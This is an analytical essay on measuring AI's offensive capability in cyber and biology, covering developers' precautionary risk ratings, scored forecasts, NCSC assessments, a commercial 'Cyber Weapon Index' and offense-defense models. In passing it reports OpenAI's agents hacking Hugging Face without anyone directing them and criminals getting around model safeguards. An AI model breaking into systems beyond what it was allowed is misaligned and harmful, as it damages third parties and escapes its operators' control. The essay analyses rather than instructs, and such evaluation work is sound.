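None of this shows that the designations were mistakes. A developer that acts on a 12% chance should expect most of its alarms to be false, so one or two false alarms are little evidence of whether its rule is good. The better criticism is that the developers haven't resolved their own uncertainty. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra's hacking in less than four weeks, because testers can check directly whether an exploit works. Answering the equivalent question in biology requires trials with people, which take months,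 and nobody has published any for 2026 models. A precautionary biology rating could therefore stay in place for years without anyone learning whether it was necessary.

### How should a comparison count them?

A precautionary designation is a developer's judgment that the chance of an offensive capability is too high to ignore. A comparison of offense and defense should therefore count it as a probability, ideally one the developer publishes, and not as a capability. Because the judgment comes largely from test scores, a comparison that already includes those scores shouldn't count the designation as separate evidence. If a developer carries a rating over from one model to the next without giving new reasons, the comparison should count it only once.

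The protections that follow a designation count toward defense to the extent that they work. Anthropic's filters on Opus 4 didn't change its assessment of the model's abilities, but they reduced the dangerous help ordinary users could get from it. Counting the designation toward offense while ignoring the filters would treat a safety measure as an increase in danger.

OpenAI's Critical rating should count as a sign of AI's offensive potential, but its weight depends on the evidence behind it. The browser and operating system exploits show what Astra could do without its usual safeguards. How much of that capability an attacker could use depends on whether they could get the same access.

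## How well did experts foresee these milestones?

Forecasters have tried to predict AI's test scores, developers' risk ratings and the harm that people do with AI. Their forecasts of general test scores for 2025 were fairly accurate, but models passed hacking and virology milestones earlier than most forecasters expected. Most also overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Nobody can yet tell whether their estimates of catastrophic risk were accurate.

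### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of 30% isn't wrong just because the event happened, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. The Brier score measures how far a probability p was from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(p − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In a survey about 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cyber and a 30% chance that it would raise the one for CBRN weapons. OpenAI raised both, so the scores were:

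(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports r, they should expect a score of p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is lowest when r equals p. It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

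### Forecasts of test scores

The website AI Digest ran the survey from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025, and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). They were closer to young AI enthusiasts than to senior experts. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

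Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical method instead. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and extended the line into the future. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert each rating into a test score.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Survey's median forecast for end of 2025 | Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for January 2026 | Actual score at end of 2025 |
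|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (professional hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | n/a | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | n/a | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts were fairly accurate overall, partly because of its timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% too low, and afterward it was about 10% too high.

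In percentage points, both groups underestimated progress most on Cybench, the only hacking test. Respondents expected the odds of solving a task to triple, but the odds rose more than eightfold. After reading explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI suggests two reasons: many hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, and many thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

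Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when models would reach 90% on Cybench. Their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task by early April, so the milestone arrived at the start of the interval or before it. The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it relied mostly on models that predated reasoning models.

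Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, later used their forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified to argue that nobody should have been surprised by AI's hacking ability. He told a congressional subcommittee that the forecast was "largely on point" and that the newest models' cyber abilities followed a long trend. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But the paper with the SWE-bench forecast also had one for hacking, which was 16 points too low. AISI and Epoch AI both found Mythos Preview ahead of the earlier trend in hacking. Meserole's better evidence is that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws in real software since 2024, which made the direction of progress clear, though not its pace.

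The SWE-bench forecast also had little room to be too low, because no score could exceed 87% by more than 13 points.

AISI itself underestimated the newest models. It had expected Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, to remain unbeaten for much longer. It doesn't seem to have published a date or a probability, so nobody can measure how far off it was.

### The virology milestone

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

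The main question was how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then answered again on the assumption that AI had reached various milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimates:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
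|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

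These forecasts don't show that the risk is now 1.5%. Anyone who held both median views must have given AI at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Such a person would have taken so early a success as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than expected. Some of the increase to 1.5% probably reflects that inference, rather than any danger from a model that answers virology questions well.

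The estimates are also not very consistent with each other. A model that lets half of all non-experts make live influenza virus should be far more dangerous than one that does well on a written test, yet the experts' median estimate was slightly lower for the first model. Such small probabilities are hard to estimate, so I trust the direction of the changes more than their size.

The reassuring figure of 0.4% assumes that governments require frontier models to stay closed, that developers protect them against jailbreaks, and that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders. Since that forecast, developers have published the weights of models that trail the frontier by only a few months.

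### A forecast about novices

The institute also collected forecasts for the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and these can be compared with the trial's results. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of participants would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
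| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts, though the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

The forecasters' medians imply that AI would make success about 2.25 times as likely, which the trial can't rule out. But it does rule out an absolute success rate near 27%, because the result for people with models is compatible with a true rate of at most about 13%.

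Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and reconsidered the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their definition covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that if researchers repeated the trial, 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

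This seems to be the only expert panel published in 2026 with a resolved question about dangerous biology. There doesn't seem to be an equivalent for cyberattacks.

### Forecasts of developers' ratings

Forecasters in the AI Digest survey estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk ratings in four areas during 2025. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, from its framework and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecaster had put the chances of those increases at 60% for cyber, 65% for autonomy and 30% for CBRN. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The score depends heavily on the CBRN question, without which it would have been 0.14.

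The evidence doesn't fully support Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biology. OpenAI gave its first High ratings in biology as a precaution, not because it had found that the models were that capable. A forecaster could therefore have judged the models correctly and still lost points for not predicting OpenAI's caution.

Questions about a developer's ratings are useful for anyone who needs to know what it will do next. But they are a poor test of whether experts understand the danger, because a company can change its thresholds or how it treats uncertainty without changing its models.

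### The record of Britain's cyber agency

The NCSC has published forecasts about AI and hacking since January 2024. It expresses probabilities in set phrases from the British government's scale, where "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%.

The January 2024 assessment, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked two years ahead. The next one, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. Several of their judgments are specific enough to check:

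| Date | Judgment | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Probably right, but hard to verify |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | Apparently right |
| January 2024 | AI will give attackers little or no help in moving through a network | Plausible for most of the period, but now out of date |
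| May 2025 | AI will almost certainly increase attacks on systems with known flaws by 2027 | Looks right |
| May 2025 | Skilled criminals will highly likely adapt AI tools made for security testing | Right |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Looks wrong about models, unsettled for attackers |

The NCSC's forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks is hard to verify because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The NCSC (2024) reported later that year that criminals were using AI to increase both, but the agency was confirming its own forecast and gave no count. The forecast also assumed no major breakthrough in AI.

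The NCSC deserves more credit for its prediction about security-testing tools. In May 2025, it expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial testing tools, then offer the results as a service to less skilled ones. The attacks of autumn 2026, which used repurposed testing frameworks and illegally resold model access, fit this closely. They also fit the agency's expectation that AI would improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack.

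The NCSC's judgment about full automation has held up worst. It wrote that skilled people would have to remain involved. Since then, OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face without anyone directing them, and GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over a hardened test network by itself. Neither case involved a criminal, and the test network had no defenders watching it. If we count the event as having happened and read "unlikely" as 30%, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49. Even if an agency uses "unlikely" correctly, about three in ten of the events it describes that way should still happen.

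Most of the NCSC's "almost certain" judgments predicted that existing trends would continue, so they were useful warnings but unlikely to be wrong. The May 2025 assessment also included the sentence "Technical surprise is likely," which is sensible advice but makes the assessment's other predictions harder to prove wrong.

Short-term forecasts can be easier to check. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months. Attacks had not risen comparably by September, but they had by November.

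### What the NCSC expects by 2028

In November 2026, the NCSC published new judgments in its annual review and in a separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). According to Constantin (*NCSC annual review*, 2026), the agency's review calls it highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and equally likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue their political goals.

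The ransomware judgment is the better forecast because investigators could confirm that such an attack occurred, provided they can recognize AI-powered malware. The forecast that uses "routinely" is harder to check because that word is much vaguer and states hide their operations.

News coverage made the forecast sound more certain than it was. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) uses "will" in its headline but "likely" in its summary. The headline of the NCSC's own *Cyber chief* (2026) also leaves out the probability. "Highly likely" allows a 10 to 20% chance that no such attack happens.

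The forecast may already need an update. In December, the NCSC published a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If it hadn't anticipated that change in November, its judgments for 2028 could prove too cautious.

### Do scores arrive early and harm late?

Some of the evidence fits this pattern. Models beat expectations on the virology test, Cybench and Zero Energy, while novices with AI did much worse in the laboratory than forecasters expected. Attacks also lagged well behind the rise in hacking scores.

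But scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than forecasters expected, while AI companies' revenue grew much faster. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. Revenue shows that people were using the models, though it doesn't measure harm.

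Some cyber harm may be arriving earlier than experts forecast. The NCSC judged that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Attacks on known flaws were already rising by November 2026.

The sample is too small to show whether experts tend to forecast too low. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, three independent ones would all be too low an eighth of the time. The virology, Cybench and Zero Energy forecasts also aren't fully independent. Reasoning models improved quickly at all kinds of difficult work, and failing to foresee that could explain most of the misses.

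We have no sample of outcomes for testing forecasts of catastrophic harm. Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without such an epidemic is only about 1.2% more likely on the first estimate than on the second (0.997/0.985), so it would take nearly 250 such years to favor the first by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favor the second by 5 to 1. We have to judge these estimates by the reasoning behind them and by how well the same experts predict things that can be checked sooner.

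### Which forecasts people notice

Models that pass a test years earlier than forecast make news, but accurate forecasts usually don't, including the one for FrontierMath, which was within a point of the result. People can also select accurate forecasts to argue that nothing surprising has happened, as Meserole did with SWE-bench Verified.

Long-range forecasts can also look too late when they are checked before the forecast date. If everyone expects 11 milestones in 2030, and they arrive one a year from 2025 to 2035, the forecasts are right on average. But by the end of 2026, the only two milestones to have arrived are five and four years early, and none can be late until after 2030.

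The virology result alone doesn't show how well experts forecast AI capabilities in general. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about 13 possible capabilities, most of which they expected between 2030 and 2040. It reported that models had reached one and probably a second. The experts were badly wrong about the virology test, but their dates for the others could still turn out to be right, or too early.

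The AI Digest survey mostly avoids this problem because it fixed its questions in advance and they all closed at the end of 2025. Of its five test scores, two were well above the median forecast, one was below it and two were very close. These results are much weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI than the best-known misses are, although the hacking score was one of the two that forecasters underestimated.

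## How are evaluation trends used to compare offense with defense?

Reports on whether AI favors attackers or defenders often start from rising scores on hacking evaluations. These scores show that models have become much better at work attackers need, but they don't measure how much defenders have gained from the same models. The reports therefore have to use an argument to assess defenders' gains, and much of their conclusion depends on it.

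### What published comparisons conclude

Withers wrote *Tipping the Scales* (2025) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization, when scores were much lower than they are now. On Cybench, the set of professional hacking puzzles, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen from 20% in February 2025 to about 55% in May. On OpenAI's professional-level challenges, the company's best score had risen from 23% to 59%. Withers concluded that AI was helping defenders on the margin, but that this could reverse.

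The scores support only the premise that models were improving quickly. Even there, AI Digest's survey had listed a best Cybench score of 35% in late 2024, so the steep rise from 20% partly reflects the choice of starting point or test setup. The rest of the argument doesn't use scores. AI lets defenders monitor whole networks and react at machine speed, tasks that people do badly. But Withers thinks the best models could become too expensive for defenders who have to cover everything, attacks could become fully automatic, and unreliable AI could hurt defenders more than attackers, who care less about collateral damage. The report gives more space to a shift in favor of attackers because it would be so serious, not because the evidence for it is stronger.

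To illustrate the cost argument, suppose a thorough search of one system costs $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on AISI's Zero Energy range. A company with 5,000 systems would pay $840,000 to search them all, while an attacker who picks ten would pay $1,680. But many of those systems run the same software, and a single search by its maker can serve every customer. The argument is therefore stronger for a company's own code and settings than for common products.

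Nine months later, the National Academies judged instead that attackers have the near-term advantage. Their overview of the changing landscape cites no test scores and notes that there are no widely accepted frameworks for evaluating AI's cyber abilities. They argue that AI can compress reconnaissance and flaw-finding into fewer steps more easily than it can speed up patching. Cybersecurity Dive reports a survey of experts in which 57% said AI was helping attackers more in the near term, although more than 80% thought it would very likely improve every defensive ability the survey covered. These answers are compatible because AI can help both sides while helping attackers more.

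Britain's NCSC drew a narrower conclusion from a single result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called Zero Energy "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. The NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet recognized security standards. It advised organizations to take systems off the internet where they can, patch the rest within hours, and replace any that nobody can maintain.

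The models in Zero Energy effectively started inside the network, so the result is weak evidence about how easily they would get in from the internet. It still supports the advice, because the chance of a takeover is the chance that an intruder gets in multiplied by the chance that they succeed once inside. If the chance of success inside rises from 10% to 80%, halving the number of break-ins prevents eight times as many takeovers as it would have before. This holds whether AI favors offense or defense overall.

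The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. Four to seven months after GPT-6.2 Astra's November release is March to June, so a forecast of 2027 as a whole leaves room for error.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

The most direct attempt to turn scores into a ranking of offensive power comes from a company that sells cyber services. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tests nine American and nine Chinese models and gives each a Cyber Weapon Index:

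CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets in an attack, from studying the network to controlling it, with and without stolen login details. Booz Allen took the attack results from the network's logs and sensors rather than from the models' claims. Claude Mythos scored 80, and the next-highest model, Grok-4.5, scored 49.

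The index is an average, so models with the same index can differ in how far they get in an attack. Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 both have an index of 38. Muse Spark got as far as controlling the network, despite scoring only 20 for finding flaws, while Kimi K3 scored 38 on both parts of the index and got no further than moving between machines.

The scores don't fully support some of the conclusions. Booz Allen sees "no substantial differentiation" between American and Chinese models, but the published scores average 38 for the American models and 19 for the Chinese ones. Those averages depend on which models the company chose, but it also acknowledges that the leading Chinese models trailed the frontier.

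Booz Allen also expects that within six months most models will be able to complete a whole attack. The index can't support that date, because it is a single round of tests and doesn't measure how fast models improve. The median score was 28, and eight of the 18 models scored zero for finding flaws. A separate test, in which Claude Sonnet with an attack scaffold rivaled Mythos, is better evidence for the forecast. But that result also weakens the index's ranking, because the index tests models without such scaffolds.

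The report has no comparable index for defense. It states that Booz Allen's own methods, such as deceiving the attacking AI, cut attackers' success by more than 95%. The company doesn't report how many attempts this covers or how often the defenses disrupted legitimate users. It has a commercial interest in both alarming attack scores and impressive defense scores, so an independent test of the 95% figure would be more useful than a more precise index.

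### Could the same progress favor either side?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, increases in investment favored offense at low levels of investment and defense at high enough levels. They suggested that AI could have similar effects where it scales up things people already do.

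A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has n flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. An attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^n

For a program with 20 flaws, this gives:

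| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

A rising score for finding flaws could favor either attackers or defenders, depending on what share of flaws models already find in real software. If both sides go from finding 1% of flaws to 10%, attackers gain enormously, but if both go from 90% to 99%, defenders gain just as much. Nobody seems to have measured that share well.

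The detection rates in the table that favor defenders may be a long way off. Withers argues that complex software built with current methods contains an effectively inexhaustible number of flaws. If there were 2,000 flaws instead of 20, the attacker would have an 86% chance of a usable one even if both sides found 99.9% of them.

Defenders also have to install their fixes. If only a share s of the fixes reaches a system, the chance that a given flaw is usable becomes p(1 − sp). With 20 flaws, perfect detection on both sides and 90% of fixes installed, the attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one usable flaw. Installing more fixes can lower that figure even though investing more in finding flaws can't.

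A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, argues that if both sides have comparable tools for finding flaws, the advantage will come from what people can still add, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment or help from insiders. Scores for finding flaws would then measure a skill that no longer decides the outcome.

### Can attackers use AI more freely?

The example assumes that defenders can act on what AI finds. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that they often can't, because a defender's AI works on live systems and doesn't always get a clear sign that it has succeeded. According to Martin, Chismon starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggled to keep pace.

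Chismon's objection is about deployment, and it would hold even if models were equally good at attack and defense. But it applies to some kinds of defense much more than others. A software maker can have a model write a fix, test it on a copy of the program and confirm that the exploit no longer works before touching a live system. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC divide defensive uses into hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The objection is strongest against automated responses. Investigation is safer because a mistaken summary doesn't shut down a system. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International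 Studies (CSIS).

Automated responses also vary in risk. The NCSC's framework for judging them considers their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one office laptop for ten minutes is much less risky than changing a hospital's firewall. Some attackers have to avoid mistakes too, because a spy whose tool crashes a server may lose access that took months to get.

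Chismon is probably right that attackers can currently automate more of their work than defenders can, especially criminals who can easily switch from one victim to another. This imbalance may not be permanent. The NCSC is building an automated defense system called Cyber Shield, although Chismon acknowledges that making automated defensive actions safe is an unsolved problem.

### Comparing a test with everyday practice

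A common error is to compare what attackers could do in a test with what defenders have actually deployed. Each row below has one figure or finding from a test and one from the real world:

| | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Offense | GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts | In autumn 2026, attackers mostly exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about |
| Defense | Systems in DARPA's competition fixed 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found | By late May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported |

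Comparing Zero Energy with the patching figures gives 100% for offense and 14% for defense. Using the DARPA result instead raises the defense figure to 80%. These percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the balance between offense and defense. Most of the apparent gap between 100% and 14% comes from comparing a test with everyday practice. According to CSIS, the AI systems in DARPA's competition also produced 11 patches for the 18 real flaws they found, a weaker defensive result from the same event.

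The error can also favor defenders. Booz Allen's 95% reduction is a test result, so subtracting it from the number of attacks on companies without those defenses would be a mistake.

### Counting a shared ability as offensive

Another error is to count every gain in hacking ability as a gain for attackers, since defenders also need to find flaws and prove that they are exploitable. Half of Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index measures skill at finding flaws, so its name is about as misleading as "software repair index" would be.

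Withers gives an example of offensive skill used for defense. XBOW, a company that clients pay to break into their systems and find weaknesses, reported that GPT-5 greatly improved its automated testing.

The same ability can help attackers and defenders by different amounts. An intruder who takes control of a network can profit immediately, while a tester who does the same still has to persuade somebody to fix the weakness. Comparing offense with defense therefore requires an estimate of how much each side gains from the ability, which a single score can't provide.

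### Reading longer tasks as greater harm

Booz Allen writes that the "exponential trajectory and impact" of AI-enabled attacks are inevitable without immediate action. Harm from attacks can grow at a very different rate from the length of tasks models can complete, even though a steep trend in model capabilities makes such claims sound plausible.

At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a two-hour time horizon grows 5.9-fold in a year, to almost 12 hours. Under the logistic curve used for time horizons, with k equal to 1, success would rise from 80% to 96% on a half-hour task, a factor of 1.2, and from about 5% to 23% on a 40-hour task, a factor of 4.8. A year of rapid progress may therefore add little harm if most profitable attacks are short, but it could add a great deal if a valuable kind of attack takes 40 hours.

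Harm also depends on how many people attack, whom they target and how much each victim loses. The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026, but no public count shows whether these attacks grew anywhere near as fast as the time horizon.

### Why do tests cover attacks better than defense?

Attacks are easier to score than defenses because a computer can check thousands of times whether an exploit gave the model access. Withers points out that this feedback is also useful for training, since developers can automatically reward a model for each flaw it exploits. Abilities that are easy to test may therefore improve faster.

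A successful defense often looks the same as no attack at all, so evaluators have to supply an attacker to test it, and the score then depends on that attacker's skill. They also have to count false alarms, which a detection rate leaves out. Suppose a tool catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a network with a million events a day, ten of them malicious, it would raise about 10,000 alerts, of which only about one in a thousand would be real.

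The lack of defensive trend lines is therefore weak evidence that defense isn't improving. The National Academies describe a similar problem in the early internet era, when people could easily demonstrate what a new technology did but struggled to measure its security, and often gave security lower priority.

Repairing a known flaw is one of the few defensive tasks with a clear test. BountyBench (2025), from a team at Stanford University and elsewhere, includes this task and measures both offense and defense on the same 40 flaws in real software. Companies had paid people between $10 and $30,485 for reporting these flaws. AI agents had to find a flaw, exploit one the researchers described, or patch it.

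OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the o4-mini model, patched 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422 in bounties, but exploited only 32.5%. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% and patched no more than 60%. Whether offense or defense looked stronger depended on the agent, even on identical flaws, so the results give no single balance for AI as a whole. All the agents did much worse at finding flaws, and the best found 12.5%, worth $3,720. These models are now old, but testing attack and defense on the same flaws is still a better basis for comparison than an attack score alone.

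Measuring results in dollars gives more weight to flaws that companies consider serious, but a bounty reflects what a company pays for a report rather than the losses an attack would cause. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of exploiting a flaw and causing $1 million in losses, and a patch would reach 60% of the exposed systems in time. If losses are spread evenly across those systems, the patch prevents an expected $30,000 in losses, even if the company paid $500 for the report. BountyBench also assigns no dollar value to exploitation, and it counts a patch that works in the test whether or not users have installed it.

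### What should a careful citation state?

CSIS recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. One of its examples is research in which AI designed the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers made and tested nearly 300 of these genomes, and 16 produced working viruses. They needed specially trained models, DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory screening, so the result matters much more for a well-equipped laboratory than for a novice.

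CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should measure. They also work as a checklist for anyone citing a score, as the Zero Energy result shows:

| What to state | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and its threshold | Administrative control of part of one simulated company network, without theft or damage |
| The actor and what they already have | Someone with the model's safeguards off and a foothold in the network |
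| The bottleneck that the model weakens | The skilled work of moving through the network |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise | 12 successes in 12 attempts, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, with no human comparison and no test of concealment |
| The remaining human steps and physical constraints | Choosing a victim, getting in from outside, avoiding a security team and profiting |
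| Whether the ability also helps defense | Owners could use it to test their own networks, but AISI didn't measure the benefit |

A citation should also give the date, model version, token budget and, if the claim is about ordinary attackers, the best open-weight result on the same test. If a developer's risk rating relies on that test, the citation shouldn't present the rating as separate evidence.

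For Zero Energy, one sentence can cover most of this: "In November 2026, with its safeguards off and a foothold already inside, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network that nobody was monitoring in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168."
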